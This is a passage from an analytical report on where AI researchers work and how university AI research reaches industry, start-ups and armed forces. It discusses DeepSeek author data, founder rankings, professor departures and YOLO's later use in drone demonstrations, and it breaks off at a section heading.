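Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that researchers' moves to top firms reduce the number of published papers by about 1,000 in AI and 2,000 in the rest of computer science each year. This is a substantial loss, though the three main machine learning conferences alone published more than 9,000 papers in 2024. The estimate covers only publications, and some of the research probably continues in secret.

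Jurowetzki and colleagues found that the research people do publish after moving to companies tends to be less novel and have less impact. Companies may steer them toward products or hold back their most original work. Timing could also explain part of the result. If companies hire people just after an unusually successful paper, the next few papers will probably look weaker wherever those people work. The comparison between accepted and rejected authors is less prone to this problem, but it is about who gets hired, not the quality of their later work.

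### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model matched leading American systems on several tests of reasoning. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reconstructs the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five main papers, using the institutions listed on their publications in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. In June 2026, Zegart and Johnston published an update through the Hoover Institution that added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

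| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Authors of every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

In the first study, 98% of authors with known affiliations had been at a Chinese institution at some point. Of these, 53 had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes, 21 to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua. Of the 49 with American experience, 31 had spent only one year in the United States and nine had spent five or more. Three of those nine still had American affiliations.

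The update found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had returned. Zegart and Johnston conclude from this that America trains researchers who then leave, and that China can now produce frontier researchers who never go to America.

The evidence for the first lesson is weak because of how the study chose its people. Someone who writes papers for a Chinese company will usually be living in China, so those with American experience will mostly be people who returned. The study could not have included Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with Chinese researchers already in America, most of whom stayed. Surprisingly, about 30% of the mobile authors in the DeepSeek result did not end up in China. Some may have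 left the company or worked with it from abroad, but others may never have gone abroad.

### Authors who share a name

Chinese names are hard to tell apart in Roman letters. She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, note that the 100 most common surnames cover about 87% of China's population. Given names written with different Chinese characters can also have the same Roman spelling, so "Wang Wei" may be any of several names and a very large number of people. When the researchers converted the author names on 65,241 Chinese physics papers into Roman letters, the number of distinct names fell from 81,177 to 68,601.

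OpenAlex uses software to work out which papers belong to the same person. According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* page, the software compares names, co-authors, institutions, topics and citations, along with ORCID numbers, which researchers can register to identify themselves. The software can mistakenly split one person's papers across several profiles or merge several people's papers into one, according to the same page.

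Merging different researchers' profiles could seriously distort the DeepSeek study. If OpenAlex combines an engineer in Hangzhou with a chemist of the same name in Texas, the engineer's profile will wrongly show an American career and all the chemist's citations. Splitting one researcher's record has the opposite effect, since the years abroad may be in a profile that nobody checks.

Shi, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Research on the Applicability of Author Identifiers in Scientific Paper Databases*, compared OpenAlex's author records with the known publications of 825 Chinese scientists. Only 39.7% of the papers that OpenAlex assigned to these scientists were theirs, and it overstated their paper counts by nearly 200% on average. Scopus, a commercial database, got 83.1% right.

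They then repeated an earlier study of whether young Chinese scientists publish more after returning to China than similar scientists who stay abroad. The original data showed a clear advantage for those who returned. With OpenAlex's data, the effect was no longer statistically significant, which raises doubts about using OpenAlex to study return migration.

The figure of 39.7% may make the current system look worse than it is, because OpenAlex introduced better software in July 2023 and the test may have used older records. But *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) found that OpenAlex still had trouble separating people with identical names. In October 2024, Priem told users in *recent bugs in name disambiguation* (2024) that adding ORCID data had introduced new errors, which OpenAlex hoped to fix in January 2025.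 Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025. As recently as May 2026, *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) reported a profile that seemed to mix an author with a biomedical researcher.

Zegart and Johnston do not describe a step for removing namesakes, and their results contain signs of the problem. Their list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and Zero to Three, a charity for babies and toddlers. It also includes ORCID and Creative Commons, whose names appear in the small print of many papers. OpenAlex acknowledges in *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* that its software can link researchers to organisations they have nothing to do with, so some of these errors may not involve namesakes.

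Some individual careers in the study also look wrong. It lists Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, among people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but he is widely reported to have gone from Zhejiang University to a hedge fund in Hangzhou. It also lists Minghua Zhang as a DeepSeek author who spent more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where a professor of that name studies the atmosphere.

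In both studies, 31 people wrote every DeepSeek paper covered, which was five papers in the first study and seven in the update. Anyone on all seven must also have been on the first five, so these are the same people. The first study found that 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations in 2025, and the update found ten in 2026. It is unlikely that four core members of DeepSeek's staff took posts abroad in between while still writing its papers. Changes in OpenAlex's records are a more likely explanation. The studies also differ on earlier data, since the first gives this group's median citations as 501 and the update gives the earlier figure as roughly 700.

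Merging different people's records would make the main finding an underestimate, because some people who never left China would appear to have had foreign careers. The number with American experience is especially doubtful, since one wrongly attributed paper is enough to add a year in America to someone's record. Without the 31 people whose records show only one year there, the share with American experience in the first study would fall from 24% to 9%. Some of those short stays were surely real, so the true share is probably between the two figures.

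Other gaps instead overstate how many researchers stayed in China. For example, someone who took a master's degree in London without publishing anything would appear never to have left. The update also has no affiliations for 85 of its 356 authors, so the share with only Chinese affiliations could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, even if the records for the other 271 are correct. It still seems safe to conclude that DeepSeek recruited mainly from Chinese universities, especially since nearly all the NeurIPS authors who work in China took their first degrees there.

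The citation figures are much less reliable. Zegart and Johnston use them to argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than news reports suggested, and compare those staff with 265 authors listed on a paper about OpenAI's o1 model. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the median OpenAI author 338, but the 31 core DeepSeek authors had a median of 501. Comparing DeepSeek's core team with OpenAI's full author list favours DeepSeek. Merging the records of people who share a name probably also inflates DeepSeek's figures more than OpenAI's, since far more of DeepSeek's authors have Chinese names.

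The rise to 681 citations by 2026 does not show that DeepSeek hired more experienced people either, because its 2025 papers became famous and their citations count towards every author's total. Many of those authors are not researchers in the usual sense. Of the 197 people on the V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

A better study is feasible. She et al.'s method, which uses co-authors, institutions, citations and the content of papers, did almost as well with Roman spellings as with Chinese characters in a small test of 80 pairs. A Chinese-speaking researcher could also look up the thesis and CV of each of the 31 core authors.

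### Who works at American laboratories

The staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory looks very different from DeepSeek's. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that the 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named when he announced the laboratory in June 2025 were all immigrants who had studied in other countries. Seven were born in China. American universities may still have helped train them, since many foreign researchers at American companies have American doctorates.

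Eleven star recruits are too few to represent a company, but the longer leaked list from the same laboratory also included many researchers from China. OpenAI's GPT-5 team seems to have relied less on Chinese universities, though many of its members may have studied in other foreign countries.

American companies can recruit from universities around the world, while DeepSeek draws mainly on one country's. This gives American companies access to more people but makes them dependent on immigration policy. Meta received approvals for about 6,300 skilled-worker visas in 2025, second only to Amazon, although these covered far more than AI research. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers have trouble getting visas and are afraid to leave the United States in case officials do not let them back in.

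A company's own statements can also put researchers off. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat.

### Fewer computer science students

Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% between fall 2025 and fall 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Because most students stay for several years, a drop this large in one year suggests that the new intake shrank by well over 12%, or that many existing students changed subject.

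This will have little effect on company laboratories for years. Someone who starts a first degree in 2026 and goes straight on to a doctorate will finish in about 2035 or 2036. By then, companies may need very different numbers of researchers, particularly if AI systems are doing much of the research.

The effect on research may also be smaller than 12%. Most NeurIPS authors who work in the United States took their first degrees abroad, so the supply of researchers depends more on foreign graduates than on American undergraduates. The students who turn away from computer science may also be mostly those who wanted ordinary programming jobs. Enrolment figures do not measure ability, however, so they would understate the damage if the most able students left too.

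Falling enrolment could push more new PhDs into company jobs. Departments that teach fewer students usually find it harder to justify new professorships, so a new PhD who would have preferred a university post may have to join a company, even if companies offer no more than before.

### Does recruitment harm teaching?

Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has called the hiring of professors a tragedy of the commons. Each company gains from hiring a professor, but together the companies reduce the supply of new experts they all depend on. Axios reported his argument in 2018, when British universities were also complaining about Silicon Valley recruiters.

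Company recruitment looks less dangerous to universities when the numbers are compared. In the period that Gofman and Jin studied, about 15 AI professors a year left North American universities for industry. A professor may also train a dozen or more PhDs over a career and needs only one successor, so universities could keep their faculty numbers steady even if 90% of graduates went elsewhere. On this reasoning, universities can sustain themselves with 70% of new AI PhDs going to industry.

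But a growing field needs more teachers each year, and the quality of those who stay matters as well as the number. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that the most cited young researchers are the most likely to leave, which is more worrying than the 70%. A department can replace one of them with another capable teacher, but the replacement may not know how to do the same research.

Company money helps universities, as defenders of company recruitment can point out, but it comes nowhere near replacing public funding. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*, examined the acknowledgements in papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged company funding, while 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit funding. The company share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in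 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors do not always name their funders and the data leave out NeurIPS.

The claim that recruitment spreads skills is stronger when people work in both universities and companies. Houssard compared papers by academic, company and mixed teams, along with the code they released. Mixed teams did better on both, although this may be because companies choose the best academics to work with. Mixed teams also resembled company teams in their research questions and working practices. A joint appointment can give students access to company methods, but it may also lead them to study what the company finds useful.

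Permanent moves to companies do much less to spread skills back to universities, because researchers who make them publish much less. This may not matter much to a country's AI capability in the short run if the researcher joins a company at home. The harm comes later, when the students that researcher would have taught reach the job market.

Recruitment can also reduce the number of independent experts. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that in 2026 Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, who study how AI affects jobs. The three will produce research for decision-makers in government and business. The companies may give them data that no university could obtain, but governments assessing the companies' products will have fewer prominent experts to consult who do not work for those companies.

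## How graduates start AI companies

Universities often advertise the companies their graduates start, but their lists mix different kinds of company. Some use research from a university laboratory, some have a professor among their founders, and some have a founder who took a degree at the university long ago and has had little contact with it since. A single company can fit all three descriptions. Published rankings mostly count founders' degrees, which are the weakest evidence of the three that a university contributed to the business.

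### Rights, shares and leave

A company that uses university research has to settle who owns it. American universities generally own what their employees invent, and since 1980 federal law has let them keep the rights even when the government paid for the work. A start-up that needs a university's patent licenses it and pays in royalties, shares or both. Students who are not on the payroll can often keep the rights to their own inventions.

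Rules on who owns university inventions can affect whether researchers start companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) cites work by Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones, who found that university researchers in Norway started fewer companies after the rights to their inventions passed to their universities.

Licences probably matter less in AI than in drug development. AI researchers publish their methods and often release their code, so a founder can usually build on an idea without asking for permission. Much of what a founder takes from the laboratory is also know-how, which a university cannot license.

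Leave rules matter more, because a professor who can return to a permanent job loses much less if the company fails. Many universities let professors take a year or two of unpaid leave, or spend about a day a week on outside work. Gofman and Jin identified 211 AI professors who joined or founded companies between 2004 and 2018, and 70 of them kept their university posts.

### Zhipu and Tsinghua

Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, fits all three descriptions. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, founded it with several colleagues in June 2019. Its Hong Kong prospectus, which saranormous translated into English and posted online, gives the original shareholdings. The registered capital was only 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

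| Shareholder, June 2019 | Stake |
|---|---|
| A partnership that chairman Liu Debing controlled | 49.38% |
| Tang Jie | 21.97% |
| Huakong Technology Transfer | 11.99% |
| CAS Star, a venture capital firm | 10.67% |
| Four other founders, including Liu's direct stake | 6.00% |

Tsinghua held no shares in its own name. Huakong Technology Transfer's name suggests that it may have represented the university's interest, but the prospectus describes it as an independent third party.

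The prospectus does record one exchange of research for shares. In a financing round that closed in January 2022, the company Innovation Zhiyuan received 5% of Zhipu in return for intellectual property valued at 20.37 million yuan. Zhiyuan is also the Chinese name of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, so the technology probably came from there and not directly from Tsinghua. In August 2025, Innovation Zhiyuan sold less than a third of those shares for 80 million yuan, nearly four times the original value of the intellectual property.

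Investors contributed far more money than that technology was worth. Zhipu raised about 8.36 billion yuan before it listed on the stock market, and the intellectual property made up 0.24% of that. More than half came in the last round, between December 2024 and May 2025. (Press reports, including The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek's success* (2025), put the total above 10 billion yuan. They may include money that investors paid to existing shareholders, which never reached the company.)

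The state was a major investor. Five funds with clear public backing, including a Tianjin fund largely owned by a district government and another owned almost entirely by the national social security fund, put in about 2.15 billion yuan, a quarter of the total. The true share is higher because this figure leaves out several city funds. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reports a further billion yuan from Shanghai, part of which may already be in the prospectus total. The delivery company Meituan, Tencent and Alibaba's affiliate Ant also invested.

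Tsinghua mainly contributed people and a research programme to Zhipu. The company's early income came from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the links between them, and it began developing its GLM language models only in 2020, after it was founded. DIGITIMES reports that Tang held 7.4% of the shares directly while running a research centre on foundation models at Tsinghua, and that the founders and their allies together controlled 37% of the votes. This arrangement makes it hard to separate the laboratory's work from the company's.

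Zhipu still depends on investors. According to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the company, it raised about HK$4.35 billion in January 2026 in the world's first stock market listing by a developer of large AI models. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at 724 million yuan and its adjusted loss at 3.18 billion yuan. That loss was more than 150 times the value of the intellectual property that Innovation Zhiyuan supplied.

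### Databricks and Berkeley

Databricks, a data and AI company in San Francisco, built its original product on university research. Matei Zaharia began Spark, a system for processing data across many computers, as a doctoral student at Berkeley in 2009. Government agencies and technology companies funded his laboratory. In 2013 Zaharia founded Databricks with Ion Stoica, a professor, and five others from Berkeley to sell services based on Spark. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the first funding round of about $14 million.

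Spark was already open-source software, so competitors could use it too. Databricks' advantage was that it employed the people who understood Spark best. It gained most of its ability to train large language models later, by buying the start-up MosaicML for $1.3 billion in 2023, and released its own model, DBRX, the following year.

### Moonshot and two Canadian firms

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has a weaker institutional link to universities, but its founder, Yang Zhilin, has an exceptional academic record. He earned his first degree in 2015 at Tsinghua, where he worked with Tang Jie, and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Sheehan and Zhuang note that, while at Carnegie Mellon, he was lead author of widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. Some of those co-authors worked at Google, so part of his training came from a company.

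In 2016, while still a doctoral student, Yang co-founded Recurrent AI, which makes software for sales teams. He started Moonshot in China in 2023, and it has since raised more than a billion dollars. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company. Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon gave Yang his research training, but there is no sign that either licensed technology to Moonshot.

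Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, also started with former students rather than university technology. University of Toronto's *U of T leads Canada in PitchBook entrepreneurship rankings* (2025) names its founders, Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, as alumni and connects Frosst with Geoffrey Hinton. Google also played a large part, since Gomez was an intern there when he co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and Frosst worked with Hinton at its Toronto laboratory. Investors put $500 million into Cohere in August 2025 alone.

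Raquel Urtasun, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto, founded Waabi in 2021 to develop self-driving lorries. She had previously run Uber's self-driving research in the city. In both Canadian cases, the founders had learned at a large American company how to do the work on a commercial scale.

### What PitchBook counts

PitchBook, a financial data company, publishes the best-known ranking of universities by start-up founders. It looked at the education of more than 222,000 founders and counted those whose companies received venture funding between 1 January 2015 and 1 August 2026 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *PitchBook's 2026 Top Universities, Ranked By Number Of MBA Startup Founders*). Angel investment and seed rounds, usually the first outside money a start-up gets, also qualify.

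The ranking covers every industry, so a founder of a food delivery company counts as much as a founder of an AI laboratory. INSEAD, a business school, has slightly more graduate founders than Carnegie Mellon. A person with degrees from two universities counts for both.

Ranking the same universities by the money their founders' companies have raised changes the order considerably.

| Graduate founders, 2026 | Founders | Rank by founders | Capital raised | Rank by capital |
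|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 5,508 | 1 | $318.6bn | 4 |
| Harvard | 4,840 | 2 | $502.2bn | 1 |
| MIT | 3,833 | 3 | $329.6bn | 3 |
| Berkeley | 2,468 | 4 | $338.3bn | 2 |
| Columbia | 2,353 | 5 | $92.9bn | 9 |
| Pennsylvania | 2,225 | 6 | $121.5bn | 8 |
| New York University | 1,392 | 10 | $228.8bn | 6 |
| Tsinghua | 879 | 23 | $84.2bn | 10 |
| Toronto | 828 | 26 | $256.6bn | 5 |
| Princeton | 337 | 67 | $140.1bn | 7 |

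A few AI companies probably cause the largest jumps. PitchBook credits OpenAI with $181.9 billion. Two of its founders, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, earned doctorates at Toronto and New York University respectively. PitchBook presumably counts OpenAI toward both universities' totals, in which case the company accounts for about 70% of Toronto's and 80% of New York University's. Princeton's position is probably due largely to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned his doctorate there.

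The undergraduate list has the same problem. Berkeley leads with 2,380 founders, followed by Stanford with 1,997 and Harvard with 1,697. Pennsylvania is sixth with 1,466, but its founders' companies have raised the most capital in the top ten, at $309.5 billion. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *PitchBook's 2026 Top Universities, Ranked By Number Of Undergrad Startup Founders* (2026) attributes 78% of that total to OpenAI, xAI and a company called Prometheus. Pennsylvania presumably gets credit for OpenAI because Elon Musk studied there in the 1990s, but he left OpenAI's board in 2018, before it raised most of its money.

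Adding universities' totals together also counts some money more than once, because PitchBook credits a company's funding to every university with a founder in the company. Poets&Quants for Undergrads adds Berkeley's and Stanford's totals to get more than $392 billion, which double-counts the funding of any company with founders from both.

Capital totals can also change quickly. Stanford's undergraduate total rose from $102.2 billion in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *PitchBook's Best Universities for Undergraduate Founders* (2025) to $252.7 billion a year later. Founder counts are steadier, but they grow with the database. Berkeley's undergraduate count rose by 32% in a year when PitchBook analysed 28% more founders. Several Australian universities climbed about 20 places in the same year, which looks more like better coverage of Australia than a surge in new companies.

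The ranking also misses some of the strongest university links. The University of Toronto points out that the ranking counts alumni and so leaves out many companies led by professors or using the university's inventions. Urtasun, for example, took her doctorate in Switzerland, so Toronto presumably gets no credit for Waabi. By the university's own count, its community has created more than 1,500 venture-backed start-ups that raised over $14 billion in five years. PitchBook credits Toronto's graduate founders with fewer than half as many companies but about 18 times as much money.

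### Chinese universities and AI founders

PitchBook's top 100 for graduate founders includes four Chinese institutions: Tsinghua (23rd), Peking (50th), Fudan (89th) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (95th). The undergraduate list has three. Zhejiang University and Shanghai Jiao Tong, both large and strong in engineering, are not in the graduate top 100.

PitchBook probably misses many smaller Chinese companies. Companies founded by graduates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences raised an average of $147 million each, and those founded by Tsinghua graduates raised $104 million, compared with $76 million for Stanford and $40 million for Cambridge. Chinese start-ups may really be larger, but a database that included only the well-known ones would produce the same pattern. Requiring venture funding also excludes companies funded in other ways, such as DeepSeek, which began with money from its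 founder's hedge fund.

Few sources count AI founders separately, and Gofman and Jin's count by university seems to contain a mistake. The July 2022 version of their paper covers 504 AI founders who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018. It lists 125 from Stanford, 113 from MIT, 59 from Berkeley, 56 from Carnegie Mellon and 52 from Harvard. But it reports that no university had more than 11 in any year, which would allow at most 99 over the nine years. It also says that only 18% of the founders, or about 91 people, came from universities with top-ten computer science departments, which is fewer than it lists for Stanford alone. These numbers cannot all be right, though the order of the universities may be.

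### What happens when AI professors leave

The more useful part of Gofman and Jin's paper tests whether professors affect their students' chances of founding AI companies, by looking at what happened when AI professors left for industry. Comparing universities directly would not isolate the professors' effect, since Stanford attracts different students from most other universities.

They found the professors by searching LinkedIn and the names of conference reviewers. Of the 211 they identified (an earlier version counted 221), 149 took company jobs and 62 founded start-ups. For each university and year, they divided the number of departures by the number of AI professors, then averaged this rate over several years before a group of students graduated. They found the students' companies in Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, using keywords such as "machine learning" and "robotics".

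In simplified form, their model is:

ln(1 + AI founders) = university effect + year effect + β × departure rate + γ × department rank

The university effect removes lasting differences between universities, such as Stanford's location. The year effect removes changes that affect every university, such as growing interest in AI. β then measures whether a university that loses more of its professors goes on to produce fewer AI founders than it normally would.

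Estimates suggest that the number of AI founders was about 5% lower when the departure rate of tenured professors over six years was one standard deviation (two percentage points) higher. Departures four to six years before graduation mattered most. A one-standard-deviation increase in these early departures was also associated with a 20% fall in early funding for graduates' AI start-ups, or $1.66 million less than the average of $8.32 million.

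The 5% is a fall in the number of founders plus one, because the model adds one before taking the logarithm. For a university with ten AI founders a year, that means nearly 6% fewer founders. For the average university, which had only 0.67 a year, it means about 13% fewer, or one fewer founder every 12 years.

The effect was strongest when the departing professors worked on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, or had tenure at top-ten departments. It was clear for graduates with master's degrees and doctorates but not for those with only a bachelor's degree. Departures had no measurable effect on other information technology start-ups from the same universities. Gofman and Jin conclude that professors pass on specialised knowledge that students need to found AI companies.

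### How strong is the evidence?

Gofman and Jin acknowledge that professors do not leave at random. The comparison with other technology start-ups makes a general decline at the university an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a decline in AI alone. A university that was slow to invest in AI might lose its best professors and also give students less reason to found AI companies. Gofman and Jin also looked for signs that departures deterred good students, using data on 424 winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships, and found none. That test leaves out master's students, who were the largest group of AI founders.

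Departing professors might also have hired the students who would otherwise have founded companies. Gofman and Jin argue that recent departures should then have had the larger effect, because professors would hire students they knew. They also found no link between the money professors' start-ups raised and the number of companies students founded. This is reasonable evidence against the hiring explanation, at least for professors who started companies.

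The timing is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. It says that departures four to six years before graduation matter most because the students arrived too late to learn from the professor. This makes sense for a two-year master's degree, but an American doctorate usually takes five years or more, so many doctoral students in this group would already have enrolled when the professor left. The paper's introduction also says that recent departures had no significant effect, yet departures of tenured professors one to three years before graduation were associated with 17% less funding. This exception disappears when the analysis leaves out master's students.

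The funding estimate seems too large to take literally. The average university in the study had seven AI professors. If one tenured professor left, the average departure rate over three years would be 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the formula would predict a 59% fall in funding for the start-ups of students who graduated several years later. Even in a department of 30, one departure would predict a fall of 19%. Losing a professor may well reduce funding, but an effect this large is hard to believe.

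The study also includes no students who graduated after 2018, so it predates the billions that companies now spend on language models. Founders now need much more computing power, so losing a professor's teaching may matter less than access to capital. But investors may pay even more for rare expertise than they did then.

### Do universities create founders or select them?

James Milliken, president of the University of California, says in a university news story (Busiek, 2026) that PitchBook's ranking reaffirms the essential role of public universities in fostering innovation. The ranking cannot show this, because it does not measure what the same people would have done elsewhere, and a university could reach the top just by attracting future entrepreneurs. *University of Illinois Ranked 15th in Top 100 Global Universities*, published by the University of Illinois Research Park, quotes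 a more careful description, which credits the listed universities with "attracting and producing future entrepreneurs".

Gofman and Jin found that students at the same university did worse after professors left, which is evidence that universities do more than attract founders. But their method controls for the lasting differences between universities that a ranking shows, so it cannot explain why Stanford has more founders than Columbia. Stanford's lead could come from its teaching, its students' ambitions, its closeness to investors or the number of people it admits.

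Some of the missing AI founders may also have started non-AI companies. Gofman and Jin think this unlikely because the number of other technology founders did not change. But there were three times as many of those founders as AI founders, so even if every missing AI founder had switched, the number of other founders would have risen by only a few per cent, which a study of this size could easily miss.

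A doctorate seems particularly useful to AI founders, but here too it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the training and how much from the kind of people who earn doctorates. In Gofman and Jin's data, 26% of AI founders had a doctorate, compared with 9% of founders of other technology companies. AI start-ups whose founders had more academic training also raised more in their series A, usually a start-up's first large funding round.

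| Founders of AI start-ups | Average series A funding |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | $9.25 million |
| Master's degree | $12.36 million |
| Doctorate | $16.11 million |
| Professors | $19.78 million |

Investors may value what founders with doctorates know, or they may treat the doctorate as a sign of ability the founders had before starting it. A better test would compare applicants a doctoral programme narrowly admitted with similar applicants it narrowly rejected.

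Yang's career suggests that both explanations can be true of one person. He started a company as a doctoral student, so he would probably have founded something without Carnegie Mellon, but it would have been much less likely to become a leading developer of language models. The relevant training took place in the United States, but Moonshot is in China. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, two of the ten researchers who moved to China founded start-ups, compared with three of the 87 who stayed at American institutions. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but people who want to start a company may be more willing than others to move for it. A founder ranking would credit Carnegie Mellon with Moonshot regardless of where the company hires its staff and pays its taxes.

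## How university AI research reaches armed forces

Armed forces pay universities for research, buy software and equipment from them, and hire their graduates. They can also use published papers and code without contacting the people who wrote them.

### Grants, laboratories, contracts and graduates

A defence research grant usually pays for work that the university can publish. A professor proposes a project, and the agency pays for students and equipment. The agency gets no exclusive right to the method, but it influences which problems researchers study and gets to know those who solve them.

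Some universities also run separate laboratories for defence work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Full-time scientists and engineers at these laboratories build and test prototypes, and much of the work is secret. A university department with a military contract instead supplies something specific, such as a drone simulator or a piece of targeting software.

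Graduates take their skills with them when they join a defence company or agency, but few public records show how many do. *Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank on security and technology, describes six Chinese universities with links to state-sponsored hacking teams. Some help the teams recruit and others help run operations, so research can move quickly from the laboratory into use. Russia plans to train 15,500 AI specialists as part of a wider programme for AI and drones, according to Bondar (2026).

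American defence funding of university AI is hard to total because the Pentagon spreads AI research across many programmes and much of it is part of work in other fields. The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* gives some idea of the sums involved in university research across all fields. It reports that a congressional committee traced 1,400 papers from a two-year period to some 700 defence grants worth more than $2.5 billion, or about $3.6 million each. The count includes only grants that led to a paper with a Chinese partner.

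### YOLO: from a student project to drones

YOLO ("you only look once") is a well-documented example of open university research that was later used in military projects. It performs object detection, finding and labelling the objects in an image. Joseph Redmon developed it with colleagues while he was a graduate student at the University of Washington, and they introduced it in a 2016 paper.

Earlier programs ran an image classifier over many separate parts of a picture. When Redmon started, the leading ones took more than 20 seconds per image on a $3,000 graphics card, as Redmon (2021), in *Practical Computer Vision*, a doctoral thesis, recalls. YOLO uses a single neural network that processes the whole picture once. It divides the image into a grid of S × S cells, and each cell predicts B boxes that might contain an object, along with a probability for each of C kinds of object. Each box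 needs five numbers: two for its position, two for its size and one for the network's confidence. The full output is therefore:

S × S × (5B + C) numbers

A 7 × 7 grid with two boxes per cell and 20 kinds of object gives 1,470 numbers. The program then discards the boxes with low confidence.

Later versions took about 20 milliseconds per image, compared with about 20 seconds for the programs Redmon started from. A drone moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in 20 milliseconds but 400 metres in 20 seconds, so the older programs would have been useless for steering it toward a vehicle.

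Redmon put the code online, free for any use, and a newcomer could install and run it with five commands. Redmon also worked with researchers at the Allen Institute for AI on shrinking neural networks by storing each value as a single bit. This made the main calculation about 58 times faster on an ordinary processor but made the networks considerably less accurate. The thesis lists uses of Redmon's software in medicine, ecology, underwater robotics and aids for disabled people. But a detector that is fast, small and able to run offline is also well suited to a weapon.

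*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), a mostly light-hearted technical paper on object detection, ends by asking what people will do with these detectors. It notes that the military is a major funder of computer vision research, and a footnote discloses that the author's funding came from the US Office of Naval Research and Google. Redmon's talk *Computers can see. Now what?* (2018) also questioned the ethics of computer vision research once the military became interested in using it for drone warfare.

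In February 2020 Redmon announced that he had stopped computer vision research. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the discussion that prompted the announcement. The NeurIPS conference had just asked authors to add a section on the wider effects of their work, and Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should withhold because of such effects. Redmon offered his own experience, writing that he had loved the work but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore", according to *Code No Evil*, a newsletter article.

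(The same article has Redmon saying that computer vision has almost no upside and enormous risks. Synced reports a similar remark as being about facial recognition, which seems more likely, given how many good uses of computer vision he lists in his thesis.)

Grosse argued that predicting the effects of AI is difficult and that specialists should do it. Redmon replied that this was a bad reason for researchers not to think about those effects themselves. Others suggested that he use his reputation to raise awareness, or work only on medical images. Restricting himself to medicine might not have helped much, since a better method for finding tumours in scans may also be better at finding tanks in aerial photographs.

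After his departure, other people kept releasing new versions under the YOLO name. The 2018 version was the last by Redmon and Farhadi, according to *Surveying You Only Look Once (YOLO) Multispectral Object Detection Advancements* (2024). A later version, YOLOv8 Nano, ran on a drone in a strike demonstration in Sweden that the start-up Scaleout Systems described in February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, it processed 30 images a second on a small computer that hobbyists can buy, while the drone flew at about 20 metres per second.

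In another Swedish demonstration with Scaleout's software, a drone ranked several possible targets, flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds that a pilot was on standby with a continuous connection, so the flight did not fully test how the drone would behave under jamming. Neither demonstration had led to a procurement order or use in combat when Tom's Hardware reported on them.

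Weapons that choose their own targets are also older than YOLO. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters without being given their locations in advance. Cheap object detection makes similar attacks possible on targets that emit no signal, such as parked vehicles.

Once a method and its code are public, one researcher's withdrawal does little to keep them from an army. Redmon thought that harmful technologies would not get built if enough researchers considered the risks, and that may be true of unpublished work.

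### What armies add to open research

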